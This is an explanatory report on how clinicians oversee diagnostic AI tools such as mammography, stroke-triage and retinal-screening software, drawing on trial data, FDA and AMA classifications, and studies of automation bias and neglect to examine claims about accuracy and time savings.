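# Human oversight of clinical AI decision-support tools, and how claims about their accuracy and efficiency are regulated

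## What does it mean for a clinician to oversee a diagnostic AI?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Some of it is old and simple, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Newer AI products analyze X-rays, scans, heart tracings and photographs of the retina for signs of disease. Most of these products come with some form of human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which a person can check, correct, override or stop the system's output. This includes both a doctor who studies every image and one who only looks at a monthly error rate. The difference matters because makers sell these products with promises of better accuracy and less work, and both depend on what the person does.

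### A mammogram in southern Sweden

European guidelines for breast screening recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) estimated that this finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes a great deal of specialist time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång's team therefore ran a randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), to test whether software could take over part of the second reader's job.

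In the AI group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, analysed each mammogram before any radiologist read it. The company had developed it with more than 200,000 earlier examinations. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, the program scores each suspicious region on a scale up to 98, and the highest of these scores determines the examination's overall score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of examinations receive each overall score. One radiologist read examinations with overall scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

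Radiologists read every examination, so the software never cleared anyone on its own. They saw the score from the start but first read the images without marks. If the score was 8 or higher, they then read the images again with the suspicious spots marked. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman (call her back for further tests) unless the alarm was obviously false. They could take doubtful cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

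Transpara was used here for both detection and triage, which regulators treat as separate kinds of product. Detection software (CADe) marks places in an image that may be abnormal. Triage software (CADt) sorts cases by urgency or risk, which sets the order or intensity of human reading. Diagnostic software (CADx) helps a clinician judge what a finding is, for example how suspicious a lump looks. It has its own entry in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations.

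The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) product classification defines a triage device narrowly, as one that prioritises time-sensitive images for review and gives no other information from its analysis. The device moves some scans up the queue, but a radiologist still reads all the others, so a mistake delays a reading. In Sweden the score changed how many people read a scan, so a mistake there means one fewer reader.

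### Counting the errors

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 1,110 recalls and 338 detected cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that a further 82 women had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a normal screening examination and before the next one is due. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

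| AI-supported group | Breast cancer | No breast cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 338 | 772 | 1,110 |
| Not recalled | 82 | 51,851 | 51,933 |
| Total | 420 | 52,623 | 53,043 |

The usual measures of accuracy are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the screening flagged: 338 of 420, or 80.5%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy women whom it correctly left unflagged: 51,851 of 52,623, or 98.5%.
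- Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who did have cancer: 338 of 1,110, or about 30%.
- The recall rate is the share of all screened women who came back for tests: 1,110 of 53,043, or 2.1%.
- The interval cancer rate is 82 of 53,043, or 1.55 per 1,000.

Because cancer is rare in a screening population, a test can have a high specificity but a low positive predictive value. Only 1.5% of healthy women were recalled, yet about seven in ten of the recalled women were healthy.

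Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* that standard double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8% and the same specificity as AI-supported reading. Its interval cancer rate was 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the standard rate was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This shows that AI-supported reading was no worse by the study's preset 20% margin, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

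All of these percentages measure the combined performance of Transpara, its thresholds, and one or two Swedish radiologists, not the accuracy of Transpara alone. A hospital with the same software and less experienced readers could get different numbers.

### Who looks at what

The trial also shows that oversight can take very different forms. The first radiologist reviewed every case and could catch an error before it reached the patient.

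In Sweden, the second radiologist reviewed only the cases that the software, Transpara, scored highest, roughly the top tenth, and so could catch errors only in those cases. If Transpara gave a visible tumour a score of 3, the second radiologist would not review that case.

Finally, the researchers monitored the system as a whole. They planned a safety analysis for when 80,000 women had enrolled, and set a minimum acceptable rate of 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 6.1, and the trial continued. Someone who monitors a system this way can notice that it performs badly and switch it off, but cannot help a woman whose cancer it has already missed.

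The American Medical Association (AMA) has published one way of drawing such lines. It maintains the CPT code set, which US doctors use to bill for their services, and an appendix to the code set sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The AMA's editorial panel revised the definitions in May 2026. In the revised *CPT Appendix S*, the categories depend on what the software puts out and what role that output has in care:

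- **Assistive** software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification from it, and draws no conclusion. A physician must interpret the data and write the report.
- **Augmentative** software does derive such a parameter, for example a risk score, but offers no independent interpretation.
- **Autonomous** software derives parameters and generates an interpretation with no clinician involved at the time.

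The 2025 edition of the appendix gave one example of each category: an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram (assistive), an estimate of coronary blood flow (augmentative), and retinal imaging (autonomous). Under the revised wording, Transpara's marks look assistive and its score from 1 to 10 looks augmentative, so a single product can fall into two categories.

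The AMA's autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must accept or reject it. At Level II, the software will act, but first gives a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action by itself and continues unless a physician steps in, and the physician typically judges its performance over many interventions. The AMA therefore counts software as autonomous even if a physician must review every recommendation. Under a stricter definition, an autonomous system's result takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case, which excludes Level I.

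The AMA had applied these terms to 43 billing codes by mid-2026. According to *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, they help physicians understand how much oversight an algorithm needs. The terms don't indicate how serious a mistake would be. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested ranking devices that use generative AI by both their autonomy and the harm a wrong output could do, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports.

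### Why a reviewer may not catch the error

None of these categories describes how carefully the physician looks. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a substitute for looking and thinking for themselves. The bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot. In an error of omission, the person misses something the system did not flag, such as an unmarked tumour. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found both forms in an experiment with prescribing software.

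Omission looks like the harder problem in screening. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening, and 45% of interval cancers, had the top score of 10. If those shares held in the trial, a rough calculation suggests that cancer was present in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 examinations with lower scores, so a radiologist who cleared all of them without looking would be right about 99.8% of the time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. Better software can therefore make reviewers less effective, because they get less practice at catching its errors.

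### Why oversight and efficiency pull against each other

Many makers promise to save clinicians time, but checking an AI's output takes time. The average human time per case is the average number of readings multiplied by the average length of a reading. A hospital that keeps both the same saves no time, though it may find more disease. Reducing each reading to a single click would save nearly all of the time, but only because nobody would be checking the output.

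In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening took 44.2% fewer readings than standard screening. Standard screening took 109,692 readings for 52,872 women, or 2.07 per woman, while AI-supported screening took 61,248, or 1.15 per woman. Radiologists' working hours did not necessarily fall by 44%, because readings can vary in length and radiologists in the AI group went through about 30% of the examinations twice, with and without the AI's marks.

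The programme gave up the second reader on about nine examinations in ten. Going by the meta-analysis, a group of this size would have about 23 fewer cancers detected if the second reader were dropped entirely and not replaced. The AI group instead had 76 more detected cancers than the control group, so the AI's score and marks more than made up for the missing reader. However, the single readers were experienced. Only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone, and 12 of the 16 who took part read at least 5,000 cases a year.

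A clinician can therefore save time by doing less than a full reading but more than clicking to approve the software's answer. This works only if checking a proposed answer is quicker than finding one unaided, or if the software is good at picking out the cases that need a person's attention. Neither is true of every product. A maker who claims that clinicians both catch the errors and save time needs evidence for both claims from clinicians using the product in the same way.

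### What regulators do, and how many products they have let through

A medical device regulator decides whether a maker may sell a product for a stated purpose, called its intended use, and monitors the product for problems after sale. Regulators judge the intended use from the product's labelling and promotion as well as its design. For example, one US mammography triage product is intended to help radiologists prioritise screening mammograms within their normal worklist, according to a device summary on the site of Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. Proof that it does this well would not show that radiologists can safely skip the mammograms it leaves unflagged. Similarly, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* gives the intended use of the Swedish trial's version of Transpara as a concurrent reading aid. Deciding how many people should read a mammogram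 is a separate use.

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no earlier equivalent can go through De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires the maker to supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. In the European Union, CE marking shows that a product meets EU requirements, and for most diagnostic software an independent organisation called a notified body must certify this first.

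US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device, but not software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt certain imaging software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket review, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

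By that month the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, 76% of them in radiology, according to a sponsored article on BioSpace. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 on the agency's list in September, 1,230 of them in radiology. None of the 1,614 used generative AI. The FDA authorised 331 AI-enabled devices in 2025, compared with an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of the devices Mesko counted, 1,553 (about 96%) came through 510(k), which relies on comparison with a product already on the market. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

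## Where do products place the human reviewer?

A product's intended use usually determines whether a clinician first sees the case before, alongside or after the software's result, or never sees it. That order determines which mistakes a person can catch. Breast screening programmes have tried almost all of these arrangements, sometimes using the same software in different roles.

### Marks and alerts after the reading

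When software is used as a second reader, the radiologist reads the whole examination unaided before seeing the software's marks. The ImageChecker M1000, which the FDA approved for mammography in June 1998, worked this way. Its approval statement in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database describes a computer system that marks regions of a screening mammogram after the initial reading, to help the radiologist miss less.

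The radiologist does a full reading, then looks at the software's marks and can dismiss any of them. A tumour goes undetected if the radiologist and the software both miss it, or if the radiologist dismisses a correct mark. This arrangement protects well against oversights, but it can't save reading time because the radiologist checks the marks in addition to doing a full reading.

European companies also use "second reader" for software that replaces the second of two radiologists. The Berlin company Vara has a CE mark for this use. According to Vara, its AI reads the mammogram on its own, as a second radiologist would. This saves one human reading, but only one person looks at the images independently.

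Vara's software also has a feature called the safety net, which alerts radiologists when they call a mammogram normal but the software rates it highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without marks. If the alert appears, it outlines the suspicious region, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the feature and reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme. Stefan Bunk is a co-founder of Vara.

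Among the 260,739 women in the study's AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists had already judged 1,726 of these suspicious, so the alert appeared for the other 2,233. They accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and the researchers did not yet know how many of those women had cancer. The alert also doesn't appear for a tumour that the software scores as only moderately suspicious, since the threshold was set to pick out about 1.5% of examinations.

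The same product gives some of its results before the radiologist reads the examination. It tags nearly 60% of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and, according to Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a product listing based on information from the company, pre-fills the reports for those examinations. Radiologists can still disagree with the tag. In the AI group, readers sent 8,032 examinations tagged normal to a consensus conference and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may usefully exploit automation bias by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. But the same bias could make them less likely to notice a cancer in an examination tagged normal.

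### Marks during the reading

A concurrent reader shows its results while the clinician interprets the images. The FDA (2024) cleared version 2.1.0 of Transpara, the program used in the Swedish MASAI trial, for this role. According to the clearance summary, Transpara should not replace the physician's own review, and nobody should decide a patient's care from its analysis alone.

According to the summary, the user may consult Transpara before, during or after looking at the images. The same clearance therefore covers a radiologist who searches the whole breast first and one who starts from the software's marks. Both can overrule the software, but the second is more likely to miss an unmarked tumour, and probably also saves more time.

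A more sensitive threshold for flagging examinations also means more checking, because a radiologist has to dismiss the false alarms. ScreenPoint, the maker, tested the software without a radiologist. On standard digital mammograms, the software located 97.4% of cancers at a setting that also flagged 30% of cancer-free examinations, and 80.8% at a setting that flagged only 3%. If six of every 1,000 screened women have cancer, the first setting would flag about 298 healthy women and the second about 30, but the second would miss roughly one more cancer.

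In the Swedish MASAI trial, Transpara's score also determined whether one radiologist or two read the examination. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, version 1.7 gives an examination the top score of 10 if any region scores at least 60. Under MASAI's rule, a tumour that scored 60 would therefore get two readers, while one that scored 59 would get a single reader. In that paper's German study, a version with the same algorithm served as a third reader, so the same algorithm can be used to replace a reader or to add one.

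### Alerts that change the order of work

Triage software is meant to change only when a clinician looks at a case. The first product of this type, ContaCT from the US company Viz.ai, looks for large vessel occlusion (LVO), a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. The FDA granted its De Novo request in February 2018, and Viz.ai later renamed the product Viz LVO.

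According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the hospital's system sends the software a copy of the patient's CT angiogram (a scan that shows blood vessels filled with contrast dye). The software traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends. If the dye-filled stretch is shorter than a fixed threshold, the software alerts a stroke specialist, who can preview compressed images on a phone. The specialist must then open the full images on a diagnostic viewer before making any decision about care. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads every scan in the usual way. The software doesn't mark the images or remove any scan from the queue.

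The FDA's safety reasoning depends on that parallel reading. If the software misses a blockage, the radiologist still finds it at the usual time. If it raises a false alarm, the specialist loses a few minutes. The agency listed some remaining risks, including that a missed case could delay care and that an alert about one patient could push another patient's scan further back.

Viz.ai tested the software on 300 scans, about half of them with an LVO, and found a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. In 44 cases with a correct alert and a recorded time for the usual process, the alert came an average of 7 minutes after the scan, compared with 59 minutes for the radiologist's call. This comparison excludes the blockages that the software missed, for which it saved no time. Viz.ai did not run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software,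 because the product's only output is a notification. The evidence therefore did not show how a doctor would interpret a scan after receiving no alert.

### Results that take effect without a reader

Rule-out software closes cases it judges normal without a radiologist's review. In September 2026 Vara announced CE certification for this use in breast screening. According to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), the software can report clearly normal examinations without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. A monitoring system returns a site to full reading if performance signals move outside set limits. Radiologists can overrule the software on any case that reaches them, but they do not see the examinations it closes, including any that contain a cancer.

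A fully autonomous test gives a result for every patient. IDx-DR checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). Innolitics' *IDx-DR* describes it as a system for primary care that uses two photographs of each eye. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reports that it returns one of two results, either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months.

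The eye specialist will probably recognise a false positive, but after a false negative the patient goes home and may not have another examination for a year. The FDA's documents for the device, as copied on Innolitics, also warn that it detects no other eye disease. Even a correct negative result can therefore leave a patient with an undiagnosed disease that a specialist might have noticed in the same photographs.

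### Reports that a language model drafts

Generative AI can write a radiology report before the radiologist does. South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety has approved Deepnoid's M4CXR to do this. According to Kim (2026), it produces a preliminary report from a chest X-ray, covering 41 types of normal and abnormal findings. In the United States, Aidoc's First Read also drafts chest X-ray reports, which a radiologist must approve. The FDA gave it a Breakthrough Device Designation in June 2026, which is not permission to sell it. Hall (2026) reports that Aidoc acknowledges the problems of errors and automation bias with such drafts.

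The radiologist can change anything in a draft, but missing findings are harder to spot than false ones. A radiologist who reads about a collapsed lung in the draft knows to check the image for it. If the draft omits a small nodule, nothing in the text prompts that check, and a radiologist who only edits the wording will not find the nodule.

Radiologists can also use language models after reading the images. FDA guidance from January 2026 includes software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, as Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The radiologist reviews, revises and finalises the text. This software never analyses the image, so it can't catch a finding that the radiologist missed, but it can introduce a wrong recommendation. The model has an even narrower role in UpDoc, a diabetes app.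 It handles the conversation with the patient while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

### When practice drifts from the design

Clinicians don't always use a product in its intended place. On April 11, 2022, the FDA wrote to health care providers about LVO triage software in general. Information from real-world use suggested that some providers might not know what the software was for, according to the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The agency warned that using it other than as intended could lead to misdiagnosis, and so to injury or death.

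In the letter, the FDA told clinicians that the software only flags suspicious scans and should never replace an imaging physician's interpretation. The software cannot rule out an LVO, so a patient whose scan raises no alert may still have one. Every scan stays in the queue for a physician to read, flagged or not. The FDA also advised clinicians to find out which arteries their product was designed and tested for, because some products don't cover all of them. The agency added that the software can improve workflow when clinicians use it as intended.

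Relying on the absence of an alert can be dangerous even though it is usually correct. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients with suspected stroke, and 100 have an LVO. At ContaCT's tested accuracy, the software would miss about 12 of the blockages and correctly send no alert for about 806 of the other 900 patients. A doctor who took the absence of an alert to mean no blockage would be right more than 98% of the time, and could go months without noticing a mistake. But the doctor would wrongly rule out a blockage in about one in eight patients who had one, and treatment for LVO is highly time-critical.

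According to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the radiologist Vivek Bansal said any over-reliance could stem from stroke teams trying to do the right thing for the patient under tight time constraints. The FDA's letter gave no figures for how often clinicians misused the software and reported no particular injury, so it is better evidence that the FDA took the risk seriously than of how common the problem was.

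The FDA can advise clinicians, but clinicians remain free to use medical products outside the labelled indication, as BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software used for patients* notes. The agency also said it was working with manufacturers to clarify the intended use. In July 2023 it added a newly published study of the software's real-world performance to the letter and left its recommendations unchanged. The FDA had funded that study, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*.

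In PRAIM, radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest because it had better tools for suspicious cases and annotations did not transfer well between the two programs. They therefore used the AI for the easiest cases and went without its safety net on the examinations most likely to need it. In the control group, where neither radiologist used Vara's viewer, 3,140 examinations scored high enough for an alert, but the radiologists could not see it.

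The researchers had not expected this behaviour and had to change their statistical analysis to correct for the bias it caused. Unlike the stroke teams, these radiologists read the software's output correctly, but the way they fitted it into their working day bypassed one of its two safeguards.

### The arrangements compared

The table assumes that clinicians use each product as designed, except where it says otherwise.

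| Arrangement and example | Errors a person can still catch | Errors nobody sees | Where time could be saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader (ImageChecker) | False marks; tumours the radiologist first overlooked | Tumours that both the radiologist and the software miss | None; the marks add work |
| Concurrent reader (Transpara) | False marks; unmarked tumours, if the radiologist searches the whole image | Unmarked tumours, if the radiologist relies on the marks | Searching the image |
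| Triage (ContaCT) | False alerts; missed blockages, at the usual reading | Missed blockages, if clinicians treat silence as an all-clear | Waiting for a specialist, but not reading |
| One reader or two (Transpara in MASAI) | Tumours with low scores, if the single reader finds them | Tumours with low scores that the single reader misses | Most second readings |
| Alert after a normal reading (Vara's safety net) | False alerts; overlooked tumours with very high scores | Overlooked tumours that score below the threshold | None from the alert itself |
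| Rule-out (Vara's autonomous triage) | False suspicions, in the cases sent to a radiologist | Cancers in the cases the software closes | All reading of closed cases |
| Autonomous test (IDx-DR) | False positives, at the specialist's examination | Missed retinopathy and other eye diseases, until a later examination | Specialist review of negative results |
| Drafted report (M4CXR) | False statements and omissions, if the radiologist reads the image in full | Omissions, if the radiologist only edits the draft | Writing the report |

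## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

A clinician who reviews an AI's output can fix its mistakes but also overturn correct results. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the clinician does each, and on how often the AI is wrong.

### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a wrong output with probability *c* and overturns a right one with probability *o*. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs that the reviewer let through and the right ones that the reviewer spoiled:

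final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer overturns 2% of its right answers. If the reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors, the final error rate is 3.9%. If the reviewer corrects only 30%, it is 5.4%, which is worse than the AI alone. Review helps only when the reviewer removes more errors than they add. This happens when *ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and *o* is the share of its right answers the reviewer overturns. In this example, the reviewer has to correct 38% of the AI's errors to break even.

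The table keeps *o* at 2% and varies the quality of the AI.

| AI's error rate | Final rate if the reviewer corrects 60% | Final rate if the reviewer corrects 30% | Share of errors the reviewer must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 18% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 5.4% | 38% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 2.7% | Impossible |

A more accurate AI is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, even a reviewer who caught every mistake would nearly double the error rate by overturning 2% of the right answers.

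The formula counts all errors equally, although some are worse than others. A reviewer who causes several needless recalls for each extra cancer found raises the error rate but may still be worth having. The formula also compares the reviewer and AI together only with the AI alone, whereas a hospital that has no AI yet would want a comparison with its own unaided clinicians. Few experiments make both comparisons.

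### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would notice errors in advice from a large language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what such models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

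Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

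Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, based on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval in the preprint of 8.3 to 19.7. For participants' first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

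These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. As Sánchez (2026) points out in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial also doesn't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not stop flawed advice from lowering scores. A 2026 trial with a similar design tested whether a behavioural nudge could reduce this effect.

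Radiologists had already shown the same weakness. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

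| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column estimates *c* directly, and *o* is 100% minus the middle column. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the formula gives a final error rate of about 38% for the inexperienced radiologists and 29% for the very experienced. Copying every suggestion would have given an error rate of 30%, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, by about one percentage point. The test is harsh, because a radiologist who chose a grade next to the correct one still counted as wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done unaided.

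In a 2025 experiment that did include readings without AI, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with the software's marks and once without. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that, when the software had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The numbers are small, but more experienced readers were again less affected by the software's mistakes, and the most experienced seem not to have been affected at all.

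Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they had the AI's help. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports another test with an unusually high share of cancers. AI support made radiologists more willing to call a mammogram normal, lowering their sensitivity by 7% and raising their specificity by 28%.

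AI output can also make readers more confident without making them look again. In June 2026, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reported why radiology residents revised their readings after seeing an AI's results. When they changed the BI-RADS grade, it was often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

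A second opinion from a colleague can also mislead a doctor, though a colleague does not give one on every case. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it carried.

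### Doctors who discounted right advice

Clinicians can also underuse an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford. They saw each X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

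The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own judgement would have reached 0.88. But in practice, seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's without making them more accurate on average. Their estimates did become more accurate when they were given the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

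The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they showed high confidence that a disease was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the predictions were uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident, usually correctly, that no disease was present.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs:

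log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, meaning how much more common that output is in patients with the disease than in those without it. Someone who weighs everything correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. If *b* is larger than *d*, the person gives the AI too much weight, which the researchers call automation bias. If *b* is smaller, the person gives it too little, which they call automation neglect. The radiologists showed automation neglect.

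They also treated the AI's output as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of an abnormality at 4 to 1, or 80%, and the AI's output is four times as common in patients who have it. If the two were independent, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But the AI may mostly be responding to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. Among X-rays that look this suspicious to the radiologist, the output might be only 1.5 times as common in patients with the abnormality, so the odds should rise only to 6 to 1, or 86%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap but gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5) would still overestimate the odds, at 8 to 1, or 89%.

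Automation neglect alone would only waste some of the benefit. Ignoring the overlap is what causes harm, because it can lead a radiologist to overcorrect and make a wrong decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in theory, showing that extra information can hurt people only if they weigh it incorrectly, such as by counting the same evidence twice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment on how people use AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

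Physicians using a language model may have a similar problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

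Later results are better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits for doctors trained to use such tools. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a March 2026 talk on the Lahore group's research, describes significant gains in accuracy but also physicians' continued vulnerability to the model's errors.

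In the formula, automation bias lowers *c* and automation neglect raises *o*. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of the AI would probably raise both *c* and *o*, so it could lower or raise the final error rate. Reviewers need some way to tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

### From test cases to real patients

The experiments with planted errors provide some evidence about *c* but none about *e*, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. It was wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the mammography experiment and half the time in the Lahore trial. If a wrong suggestion lowers a physician's score by 28 points, the average loss is 14 points when half the suggestions are wrong but only 1.4 points when 5% are.

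It isn't clear whether *c* itself would be higher or lower in practice. Real software is wrong less often than the advice in these experiments, so automation complacency could make *c* lower. But it could also be higher, because participants in experiments know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, and researchers may plant errors that are more convincing than typical ones.

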